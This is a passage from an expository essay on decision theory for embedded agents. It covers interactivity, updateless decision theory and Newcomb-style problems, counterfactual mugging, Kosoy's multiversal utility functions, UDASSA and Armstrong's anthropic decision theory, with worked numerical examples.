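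The constant factor is also a problem, because if it could be as large as 1,000, an advantage of 8 to 1 would be meaningless. Leuenberger suggests removing this ambiguity by agreeing on one mechanism of computation, but the choice of mechanism would then affect what agents should do. The weights also depend on similarity rather than time, so a future self who has learned a great deal may count for less than one who has hardly changed, which seems strange in a measure of intelligence.

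### Inputs and outputs from local physics

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, recover the inputs and outputs of an agent that the environment simulates. Their environment has to be a universal computer and follow the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. The next state of any region then depends only on the region and its boundary, the cells around it. For a 10 × 10 region, the boundary needed to compute one step ahead contains 44 cells, and the boundary for two steps contains 96.

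They represent an agent as an automaton with an internal state, inputs and outputs. They prove that if the inputs are exactly the boundary of the internal state, the automaton is equivalent to an agent with a memory that acts on a partially observable environment. The physics therefore determines the percepts once somebody has chosen a region. This helps with the problem of Emmy's camera, but it doesn't settle which region is Emmy, since even a rock has a boundary. If her region includes the camera, her percept is the light on the lens, and if it includes only the memory chip, her percept is the signal that reaches the chip.

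Lewandowski and colleagues don't give this agent a utility function over the world. They define a measure of its behavior, "interactivity":

I = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior)

Interactivity is the number of bits that knowing an agent's past behavior saves in describing its future behavior, where behavior is the sequence of inputs and outputs and the future extends for a fixed number of steps. If the future behavior takes 100 bits to describe from scratch and 30 bits given the past, interactivity is 70. Constant behavior scores close to 0 because it is simple to describe even without the past, and random behavior does too because the past doesn't help to predict it. The claim that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting is presented as a thesis because it is speculative.

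They also argue that an agent's maximum interactivity grows with its capacity and can't exceed it by more than a constant. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates its behavior, which seems to overlook its inputs. A tiny sensor facing a screen that repeats the same 1,000 random bits would have an interactivity of about 1,000, whatever its capacity.

Interactivity is incomputable, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. One copy of a predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the score is the frozen copy's squared error minus the learning copy's. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores 0.

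The experiments have no external environment. At each step the agent produces a list of 1,000 numbers, and its only input is its previous list. A linear predictor forecasts the lists, while a neural network learns to choose lists that will score highly over the next 10 steps. Networks with several purely linear layers kept their scores up by producing something like a slowly changing wave. Adding layers raised the score a lot, and widening them raised it a little. Networks with a standard nonlinear function between the layers collapsed and produced lists with no predictable structure.

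These results are evidence about training methods more than about embedded agents. The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that instability in their training method may partly explain the difference. They didn't simulate an agent inside a universal environment, and they say they don't propose programming one in the Game of Life.

In its exact form, interactivity is a function of the history, so it could serve as an observation utility, as surprise does for a knowledge-seeking agent. The version in the experiments couldn't, because it also depends on the predictor's internal parameters, so two agents with the same history can get different scores. Neither version lets a designer specify what the agent should want. A robot that wants the greenhouse at 20 degrees and one that wants it at 5 could have the same interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues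 speculate that an agent which sustains high interactivity could also learn to maximize rewards, but someone would still have to define the rewards.

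## Closed-form utility in updateless decision theory

Slepnev doubted that a UDT agent could have preferences over its perceptions, because a utility function in UDT is a closed mathematical formula. The function has this form because UDT treats the agent's decision as a mathematical fact on which other facts depend. The agent's perceptions determine which part of its policy it carries out, but they are not an input to the utility function.

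### Decisions as facts about programs

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers a decision from the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its source code S and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return a string Y. Every program that runs S on X receives the same Y. The choice of Y also fixes the output of any other algorithm that always returns the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a very large program with S running somewhere inside it, so preferences about the universe become preferences about how that program runs.

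The agent doesn't know which program its universe is. Dai therefore gives it a list P₁, P₂, … of programs and a utility function that takes one execution history for each of them. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, the function reduces to a weighted sum

U = Σ over i of w(P_i) · u_i(E_i)

where E_i is the history of program P_i and w(P_i) is its weight. For each possible Y, the agent estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and then it returns the best Y.

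The agent usually can't calculate how a program would run, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for such facts. He left open how this intuition would work and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

This first version chooses an output only for the input the agent has received, so it can fail when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies of a robot wake up in rooms 1 and 2 and see their room numbers. They earn 10 if one turns left and the other turns right, and nothing otherwise. Each copy should turn the opposite way from the other, so neither can settle its choice separately.

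Dai's 2010 revision chooses the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ over E of M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a complete list of execution histories and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if it implements f. It finds the best mapping f\* and returns f\*(X). In the example, the mapping "left in room 1, right in room 2" scores 10, and so does its mirror image. The copies succeed as long as they break the tie in the same way, which they will if they run the same deterministic program.

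By contrast, an agent following either of the two standard theories, causal or evidential decision theory, chooses the best action given its current beliefs, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box or take both the closed box and an open one that holds 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes the problem as a program. With 1 for taking the closed box and 2 for taking both, it amounts to this:

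```
world():
    closed = 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return closed + extra
```

The program calls agent() once for the prediction and once for the choice. Both calls return the same number, so there are only two cases.

| agent() returns | Closed box | Extra from the open box | world() returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
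| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Slepnev's agent can read the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U". It then picks the proved statement with the largest U and returns the corresponding A. Here it returns 1 and gets the million.

Since agent() is deterministic, one of the two premises must be false, and in logic a false premise implies anything. If the agent returns 1, the statement "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5,000,000" is therefore true. But if the agent found a proof of that statement, it would return 2 and world() would return 1,000, so the statement would be false. An agent whose proof system proves only truths can't find such a proof.

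This argument guarantees that the agent gets the amount it expects from the action it takes, but not that it is right about the alternatives. A commenter gave an example of how an agent that uses probabilities in place of proofs can be wrong about them. Let world() return 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" and 99% to "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, so comparing the probabilities with the facts would not reveal any mistake. UDT therefore needs a mathematical intuition that is not only truthful but also gives sensible answers about actions the agent won't take.

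*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) changes the example so that the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), which always returns the same number as agent(). An agent that looked only for places where world() calls agent() would treat the prediction as fixed. If the closed box holds b, taking it alone gives b and taking both gives b + 1,000, so this agent would take both and end up with 1,000. An agent that can prove that the two programs always return the same number takes one box and gets the million.

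Nesov concludes that a problem statement shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the decision, and that the agent should derive that dependence from the definitions of itself and the world. If the world program contains three copies of the agent and a good prediction of a fourth, the agent's decision affects the output through all of them, and nobody has to mark where they are.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of a close relative of UDT, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see that taking both gets it 1,000 dollars more than taking one. Schwarz thinks it should take both, although he grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and most people who take both leave with 1,000. He judges the action by what the agent can still change once it has seen the boxes,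 while UDT judges the policy from a point before the agent has seen anything.

### Where the percepts go

The function world() has no parameters, so its output is a single constant. In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), Nesov generalizes this into a definition of preference. A set of axioms, not necessarily written as a program, defines a constant U, the actual utility. The agent's program defines another constant, A, its actual action. The agent looks for a function F that it can evaluate for every possible action and for which it can prove that F(A) = U. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. F is what decision theorists usually call a utility function, and the agent infers it from a formula with no variables.

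An agent that updates needs a variable for its history h, because it maximizes expected utility given h. A UDT agent maximizes expected utility according to its prior, so it doesn't need one. Replying to comments on the earlier post, Nesov described the agent as making one unconditional choice of a conditional plan. Its observations determine only which branch of the plan it follows.

In many problems, an updateless agent reaches the same answer as one that updates. In an example of Dai's, an urn contains 5 red and 5 white balls, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual color. The part of its policy that covers the answer after one red ball affects the score only in sequences that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The best answer is therefore 4/9, which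 is also what Bayes' rule gives. The agent ignores the worlds that this part of its policy can't affect, without changing the probability of any world.

### Counterfactual mugging

The two approaches give different answers when an agent's behavior after one observation affects worlds in which it observes something else. The standard example is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. As a closed program:

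```
world():
    heads = 10,000 if agent("tails") = pay, otherwise 0
    tails = -100 if agent("tails") = pay, otherwise 0
    return 0.5 * heads + 0.5 * tails
```

The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth 0, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that updates on learning that the coin landed tails compares losing 100 with losing nothing and refuses. Because it values only outcomes that are still possible, it gives up 4,950 in expectation. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents using causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, but would see the value of agreeing in advance.

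In a symmetric version, the loss is certain rather than expected. Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, then pays 10,000 dollars if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with 9,900 dollars either way. An agent that updates refuses to pay, because its payment never affects what it receives in the world it is in, so it gets 0 either way.

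Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability p, the expected value of paying is 5,000p − 50 and that of refusing is 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

The answer depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth 10,000q, so the agent should refuse if q is above about 0.33. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in the original calculation comes from, given that Omega has already announced the result. In UDT it comes from the prior the designer gave the agent, which no later evidence changes, so the designer can't count on experience to correct a bad prior in the usual way.

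In the program, "tails" is a fixed argument in a call to the agent and doesn't stand for what the agent is perceiving. The utility is an amount of money, and the agent only needs to work out how this amount depends on its answer to "tails".

### A utility for every possible world

Since a UDT agent never discards a world, its formula has to give a number for every world in its prior. This is easy for world(), which returns dollars, but harder for a program that computes a universe, because the output is enormously detailed and the physics may be unlike anything the designer knows. Dai suggests that the default set of worlds should be what the physicist Max Tegmark calls the Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically.

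The difficulty also affects agents that do update. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that an agent must resolve it before planning. He looks for a mapping φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, based on how the agent's actions change each of them. A state x of the new model then has utility U(φ(x)).

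Suppose the greenhouse robot's old model has two states, cold and warm. Heating leads to warm and venting leads to cold. Its new model tracks the air temperature and the thermometer reading separately, and both rise with heating and fall with venting. One φ maps a state to warm if the air is warm, and another maps it to warm if the reading is high. Both fit the effects of the two actions perfectly. But if the robot warms the thermometer with its hand in a cold greenhouse, the first φ gives a utility of 0 and the second gives 1. The old model didn't distinguish the air from the reading, so the robot can't use it to determine which one its goal was about.

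A UDT agent with a fixed prior and a fixed formula never has such a crisis, because the formula already applies to every world the agent can consider. The designer has to solve the problem in advance instead. If the formula recognizes greenhouses only in worlds with classical physics and assigns every quantum world a utility of 0, the agent will be indifferent to everything that happens in any quantum world, including the real one.

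### The glider maximizer

Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* shows how to extend a goal from one kind of world to all of them. Her example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants there to be gliders. It can influence only the cells in its forward light cone V, the region that a signal from the agent could reach. Its original utility is

U(h) = Σ over t of β^t · n(h, t)

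where h is a history of V, n(h, t) is the number of gliders in V at time t, and β is a discount between 0 and 1.

Kosoy wants to "release" the agent from its home universe, so that it looks for the Game of Life wherever it might occur and maximizes gliders there. She represents every possible universe as an infinite binary sequence x and gives these sequences the Solomonoff measure as a prior. She then fixes an encoding f, which pairs each history of V with exactly one binary sequence. The histories may break the rules of the Game of Life, so every sequence decodes to some history. The extended utility counts gliders only among the cells that obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for the others:

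U(x) = Σ over t of β^t · [n(h, t) − c · v(h, t)], with h = f⁻¹(x)

Here n(h, t) is the number of gliders among rule-obeying cells, v(h, t) is the number of cells that break the rules, and c is a positive constant. If the agent starts from a single cell, V contains 49 cells at t = 3. With β = 0.5 and c = 0.1, each term at t = 3 is multiplied by 0.125.

| History at t = 3 | Gliders | Cells that break the rules | Contribution to utility |
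|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Game of Life | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Game of Life with some errors | 2 | 10 | 0.125 |
| Random bits | 0 | about 24.5 | about −0.31 |

A commenter asked how such a function could recognize a Game of Life running on his own computer. Kosoy answered that the function doesn't have to search for one. Suppose a program P computes our universe, and a short program reads the computer's cell values out of P's output and writes them in the format of f. Running P and then the short program gives a single program whose output decodes to a Game of Life history. If the short program is 30 bits long, the combination has about 2^(−30) times the weight of P. Other programs, whose output decodes to noise, add about the same amount to the value of every policy, so they don't affect the agent's choice.

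Kosoy thinks utility functions that describe human preferences probably have a similar form. They would have an innate human model of the world in place of the Game of Life, and this model is mostly about people, their emotions and their interactions. An agent with such a utility function would care about anything that a simple program can decode into these concepts, including emulated brains as well as biological humans.

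### The choice of encoding

The encoding f seems arbitrary. One could write 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, do the reverse, or make each bit depend on all the bits before it. Kosoy argues that the choice makes little difference. If a K-bit program converts one encoding into the other, adding it to any program that outputs a history in the first encoding gives a program that outputs the same history in the second. Switching encodings therefore changes the weight of a history by a factor of at most about 2^K, which is about 1,000 for a 10-bit converter.

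A commenter replied that 2^K is a large factor. In ordinary Solomonoff induction this factor is harmless, because a bad choice of reference machine causes only about K errors before the evidence corrects it. But there is no evidence about utilities to correct a bad encoding. The commenter also argued that a designer could choose f to make the agent do something silly whenever it sees certain data. The encoding would give extra weight to worlds that fit the data and where the silly action produces gliders, and f would hardly need to be longer than a description of the silly behavior.

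Kosoy granted that the prior over Game of Life histories depends on f, but said it does so no more strongly than the Solomonoff measure depends on the reference machine. That seems right, but it is weaker than her original claim that the encoding has only a marginal effect. Suppose the agent knows of two computers running the Game of Life and can create 1,000 gliders on the first or 3,000 on the second. If decoding the first takes 20 bits and decoding the second takes 22, each glider on the first counts 4 times as much, and the agent chooses the first by 4,000 to 3,000. An encoding that adds 2 bits to the first decoder makes the weights equal, so the agent chooses the second. The agent already knows everything relevant about both computers, so it could not learn from further observation which encoding is better.

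### How much each world should count

Wei Dai questioned the Solomonoff measure because it favors places that are easy to describe, including places within a single universe. With β = 0.5, the discount at step 1,000,000 is 2^(−1,000,000). But another program can output the same history starting from step 1,000,000, and may need only 20 extra bits to specify where to begin. That step then has an effective weight of about 2^(−20). As a result, Kosoy's agent cares a lot about the distant future even if its utility function seems to give it almost no weight.

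The same effect makes some distant moments count far more than others. It takes perhaps 15 bits to specify step 10^100, but about 330 bits to specify a typical step of similar size, so the first gets about 2^315 times the weight. Dai saw no reason to care so much more about moments with simple coordinates. Kosoy replied that without some penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains (brains that form through random fluctuations) would dominate the agent's utility. Dai agreed that some penalty is necessary, but asked why it should be this one. He suspected that the Solomonoff measure only limits how much a being of finite complexity can care about different places, and doesn't determine how much it should care.

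Kosoy pictured a universal computer that runs on random bits and outputs universes. Places that are easy to locate then appear more often at the start of an output. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality is like this, which universal computer it is, and why only the output should matter. To output a history from step 10^100 onwards, the computer first has to calculate all the earlier steps, and the agent might care about those too. Kosoy conceded that it is easier to take the opposite view, that only the product of the utility and the measure has meaning. Replacing the universal computer is then just a change in the agent's preferences, so the choice of measure becomes a matter of taste. However, Kosoy added that a computable utility function can't completely remove the advantage of simple places.

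Dai also worried about worlds that no program can compute, to which the Solomonoff measure gives no weight. He imagined an alien artifact that seems to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Kosoy thought an agent should instead suppose that the artifact follows some powerful but computable theory. She also claimed that any hypothesis a program can test is computable. More precisely, if a program reads a binary sequence and outputs probabilities that converge to 1 when the sequence is x and to 0 when it is anything else, then some program computes x.

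The claim is correct. After some step N, the probability for x stays above 1/2, and x is the only sequence for which it does. A computer can therefore find each digit of x by eliminating every alternative. But the result concerns what an agent can confirm, while Dai was asking what it should care about. An agent might reasonably give some weight to a world it could never distinguish for certain from all others. Dai wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built the assumption of a computable world into an AI, since the AI might be unable to reason its way out of that assumption.

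### High-level objects in low-level physics

Another objection goes back to de Blanc's problem. People care about objects such as gliders or humans, while the simplest programs that compute our universe deal with particles and fields. A commenter thought Solomonoff induction would find the physics but not the objects, so most of the work would be defining an f that picks out the objects. The alternative, in the commenter's view, was to consider only worlds where the Game of Life is directly part of the physics and has no exceptions, not even a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Relying on such strange worlds might cause other problems.

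Kosoy replied that this treats x as a sequence of observations, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. In her approach, x has no fixed relation to any particular description of the universe. The prior includes the program that outputs particles, both alone and followed by each possible decoder. The agent doesn't need to find a single correct description, because every decoder whose output looks like the Game of Life contributes according to its length. Cosmic rays do limited damage because the penalty grows with the number of cells that break the rules, and a single flipped bit affects only a few cells.

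The commenter preferred to give Solomonoff induction a built-in simulator of the Game of Life and see where the best predictors used it. This would make the agent look for gliders where they help explain its observations. But a predictor could include its own simulator, and the commenter admitted that the tricks for discouraging this had serious flaws.

Kosoy's reply explains how the agent can find gliders, but it makes the definition of a glider very permissive. A video of a Game of Life contains the same cell values as the computer that produced it, and a short program can read them from either. The formula doesn't seem to distinguish the two, so an agent that needed fewer resources to make videos than to run simulations would make videos. That may not matter for gliders, but if the innate model is about people, the formula could give a recording of a happy life nearly as much value as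 the life itself.

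## Writing "my observations" into a closed formula

Suppose the greenhouse robot is a UDT agent and its designer wants its utility to depend on what it observes. The designer already has a function u that gives every history a number. But u needs a history as its input, and a closed formula can't contain "the history I am having now". The natural substitute is to apply u to the history of every instance of the robot and add up the results:

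EU(π) = Σ over w of P(w) · Σ over i in I(w, π) of m(i, w) · u(h_i)

Here P(w) is the prior weight of the world-program w, and I(w, π) is the set of instances that w contains if the robot's policy is π. Each instance i has a weight m(i, w) and a history h_i. Nothing in the formula stands for what the robot is perceiving, so it is closed. If every world contains exactly one instance with weight 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected utility of a Cartesian agent. In all other cases, the designer has to decide what counts as an instance, how much weight each one gets, and what happens when instances end or branch.

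### What to count

The boundaries of an instance are unclear even for people. In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), an essay on how likely an observer should consider each possible experience, one commenter asked whether an old memory that is slow to recall is part of someone's present experience. If so, the commenter saw no principled reason to exclude a notebook on the desk. It is also unclear whether a thermostat is an observer, or whether a patient whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated is one observer or two.

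Branching is a problem even if everyone agrees on what the robot is. Suppose someone copies the robot and later copies the copy. If each copying splits the weight equally, the three robots have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If all existing robots count equally, each has 1/3. All three also remember the time before the first copying, so the designer has to decide whether those early percepts count once or three times.

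If every instance has ended, a sum gives the world a value of 0 from then on, while an average would require dividing by zero.

### UDASSA

Slepnev said that UDT would need a mathematical model of how agents get their perceptions, and gave UDASSA as an example. Hal Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, summed up UDASSA as the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list about theories in which all possible worlds exist, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

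The universal distribution is the Solomonoff measure, applied here to strings that describe observer-moments. An observer-moment is a single moment of conscious experience, and scanning a brain and encoding the result could produce such a string. The absolute self-selection assumption is that you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. In UDASSA, each observer-moment's weight in the universal distribution determines its probability of being drawn.

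In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney suspects that most of the weight of an observer-moment like ours comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe, and the second, the locator, finds the observer in it. If the first part takes 400 bits and the locator takes 300, the program contributes 2^(−700) to the weight. A program that stored the brain state directly might need billions of bits. The locator serves as a bridge hypothesis, and its length determines the weight m(i, w).

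One of Christiano's critics argued that this should favor solipsism. A universe and a pointer to a brain determine the brain's state, so describing both can't be simpler than describing the state alone. Christiano accepted the inequality but not the conclusion. The complexity of a state is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and he believes the shortest program for his own thoughts computes the universe and points to his brain. The critic then pointed out that pointers can be long. For example, specifying a book's location in a library of all possible books takes as many bits as specifying its text.

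Under UDASSA, whether something counts as an instance is a matter of degree. Rice's page discusses Andy Drucker's thought experiment in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of a brain and the only key is in another galaxy. A locator can find the key, decrypt the simulation and output the brain state. If finding the key takes 200 extra bits, the simulation has 2^(−200) times the weight of an unencrypted one. A brick wall counts even less as a brain, because nothing in the universe serves as a key to it.

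But the designer still needs some test. Suppose the formula counts any output whose actions agree with the robot's policy. A 25-bit program prints "press, 20°" forever, a 27-bit program prints "repair, 20°" forever, and it takes 300 bits to generate a real greenhouse and find the robot in it. If u is high for both histories, the robot presses the switch, because the first program has 4 times the weight of the second and the real greenhouse has almost no weight. (These numbers are made up, but the histories a robot values most may well be this simple.) So the formula has to require that the world actually runs the robot's algorithm. Christiano's version has such a requirement, because his pointer has to pick out the network of causes that makes up his thoughts, but nobody has a precise definition of such a network.

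### A lottery with copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes someone who runs as a computer program and tries to win the lottery by being copied. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience the win, and merges them again. In a smaller version that is easier to calculate, the robot's ticket wins with probability 1/1000. If it wins, the owner copies the robot until there are 10,000 instances. If it loses, there is only one instance.

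If all instances count equally, the expected number that see a win is 10,000/1000 = 10, and the expected number that see a loss is 0.999. The probability of seeing a win is therefore 10/10.999, or about 0.91.

UDASSA seems to give a very different answer. A locator can find the robot when it buys the ticket and follow it from there. If the ticket loses, the locator needs no more information. If the ticket wins, it also has to specify one of 10,000 copies, which takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Each copy has 1/10,000 of the weight of the robot that loses, so the copies together have the same weight as that robot. The probability of seeing a win is 1/1000, the same as without copying.

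Yet Finney writes that even exact copies count, and Christiano writes that two simulations of a brain generally make its experiences twice as probable. They have a point, because a locator can also specify the robot's position by coordinates. A loser needs coordinates too, so locating each copy takes no more bits than locating a loser, and the copies together weigh 10,000 times as much as the loser. UDASSA adds up the weights of all programs, so the result depends on how many bits a locator saves by following the robot instead of using coordinates.

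| Bits saved by following the robot | Weight of all winners relative to one loser | Probability of seeing a win |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9,990 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 304 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.00101 |

The answer of 1/1000 holds only if following the robot saves well over 13 bits. That may be true, but nobody has written either program, and their lengths depend on the reference machine. Rice's page similarly leaves open whether a second copy takes one more bit to locate than a single observer does.

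UDASSA also gives identical copies different weights. Rice points out that an observer near some natural starting point for coordinates is easier to locate, and that needing k fewer bits to locate an observer multiplies its weight by 2^k. He finds this counterintuitive, since walking through a park changes your coordinates but doesn't make you feel more or less real. Christiano accepts that a computer's thickness can similarly affect the weight of the simulation it runs. If a computer two atoms thick splits into two computers one atom thick, the number of simulations doubles, but each becomes harder to specify, so the total weight may stay the same. If it does, the thick computer had twice the weight of each thin one.

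In a utility function, such differences give the robot an incentive to make itself easier to locate. If its history has value 0.5, doubling the thickness of its circuits adds as much utility as raising that value to 1. The robot could therefore gain utility without hijacking its inputs or changing anything it perceives.

### Betting before the draw

Suppose that before the draw, the robot can sign a contract that takes x dollars from every later instance and pays 1 dollar to every instance that sees a win. Let u be the money an instance ends up with. If the formula sums over instances, signing is worth

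0.001 · 10,000 · (1 − x) − 0.999x = 10 − 10.999x

so the robot signs at any price below about 0.91. If the formula averages over the instances in each world, signing is worth 0.001(1 − x) − 0.999x = 0.001 − x, and the robot signs only below 0.001. UDASSA weights give a price close to either of these or anywhere in between, depending on the locators.

Someone who follows intuition can end up with a mixture of the two rules. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Stuart Armstrong applied his intuitions to Yudkowsky's lottery. Before the draw, he wanted to maximize the average utility of his future copies, but as a copy he wanted to maximize his own utility. He also gave all the instances equal weight when estimating which one he was.

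With the smaller numbers used here, suppose each instance, before it learns the result, can give up one chocolate bar to receive two if the ticket won. An instance that reasons like Armstrong expects to gain 2 × 0.91 − 1 = 0.82 bars, so it accepts. But before the draw, he expects this policy to give his copies an average of 0.001 × 1 − 0.999 × 1 = −0.998 bars, so he would give up almost a whole bar to stop them accepting. Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were wrong, because anyone could exploit this reversal to take his chocolate.

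A UDT agent with a closed formula doesn't reverse its preferences, because it evaluates the policy the same way before and after the draw. It refuses the trade throughout if it averages, but if it sums, it accepts and expects a total gain of 9 bars.

A commenter objected that an agent that averages over its copies should spend all its money on lottery tickets and kill itself whenever it loses. Armstrong replied that he averages within each world, so whether the agent does this depends on the utility of a world with no copies left. Suppose the chance of winning is 0.001, and that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0.5, and an empty world is worth e. Staying alive after a loss gives an expected utility of 0.5005, and dying gives 0.001 + 0.999e, so the agent kills itself only if e is above 0.5. The formula for the average doesn't define e, so the designer has to choose it.

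### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong later developed a theory that doesn't use probabilities of being one instance or another. He presented it in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) and *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they make her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is.

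When she wakes, "halfers" think she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool here. Long-run frequencies, its usual justification, can support either answer, depending on whether one counts the awakenings or the experiments in which Beauty is right. A probability also wouldn't determine her decision, because she would still need to know whether to take into account that her other self will decide the same way.

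Armstrong's theory uses only the probability of the coin toss, the fact that identical copies make the same decision, and Beauty's attitude towards her copies. Each time she wakes, she can pay x pounds for a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she can work out which policy she wants her later selves to follow. If she adds up their gains, buying is worth ½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy when x < 2/3, as a thirder would. If she averages them, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should buy when x < 1/2, as a halfer would. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit to such a policy unless its later self will have forgotten the commitment or have different preferences.

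In another version, there is no Beauty on Sunday, and the experimenters create one or two people after the toss. Armstrong assumes that how a decision problem arose doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and utilities are the same, so these people should bet as Beauty does.

Selfish copies are harder to analyze because there is more than one way to be selfish. The two possible people, Beauty and Snow White, are identical except for their names. Heads creates one of them at random, and tails creates both. A "physically selfish" Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth 0 to her. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty ignores Snow White if both exist but cares about whichever one exists alone. The table gives utilities from Beauty's point of view.

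| World | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Highest price** | | **2/3** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

The physically selfish agent's expected utility is half that of the agent that adds up everyone's gains, so they make the same decisions. For these cases, Armstrong must also assume that agents with the same linked choices and the same utilities should decide alike. He notes that a causal decision theorist could reject this assumption.

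Another problem with averaging is that the price depends on how many outsiders are included. If Beauty averages over her copies and Ω other people, the most she will pay is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 0.5 with no other people, about 0.65 with ten, and close to 2/3 with a large population. The effect is much stronger in the robot's lottery. A robot that averages only over its own instances pays at most 0.001 for the contract. If it also averages over a million other agents, it pays up to about 0.908, nearly as much as if it summed.

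Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT. It shows how a designer can choose the weights m(i, w) by deciding how much copies should care about one another. But it assumes we know who the copies are, so it doesn't help define I(w, π). For agents that aren't identical, it also needs an agreed way to divide the gains from cooperation, which Armstrong doesn't specify.

### Where selfish values come from

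The closed formula doesn't describe a selfish agent in the ordinary sense, because it applies the same u to every instance. Suppose someone is about to copy the robot, and one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. The sum is 1 for the first choice and 2 for the second, so a robot that weights the copies equally chooses the second.

A commenter used this case in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* An egoist whose utility depends on its own perceptions would want the generous choice before the copying, but afterward it would take the 1 unit for itself. It would therefore want to turn itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

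Dai's post asks how anyone could build a selfish agent. He lists these designs:

- **A utility that depends on the agent's perceptions**, as in AIXI.
- **A fixed utility over worlds that contains a detailed description of the agent**, which a UDT agent could have.
- **A utility over worlds that changes with experience.** The agent starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

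Agents with the first or third design refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would have reason to change themselves. The second design avoids this problem, but Dai points out that humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter suggested that a pointer could replace the description. A file offset stored on a computer refers to data on that computer and stays correct if someone moves the whole machine. But a copy of the offset on another computer refers to that computer's data. Copies of a selfish robot would have the same problem, since each copy's pointer would refer to that copy.

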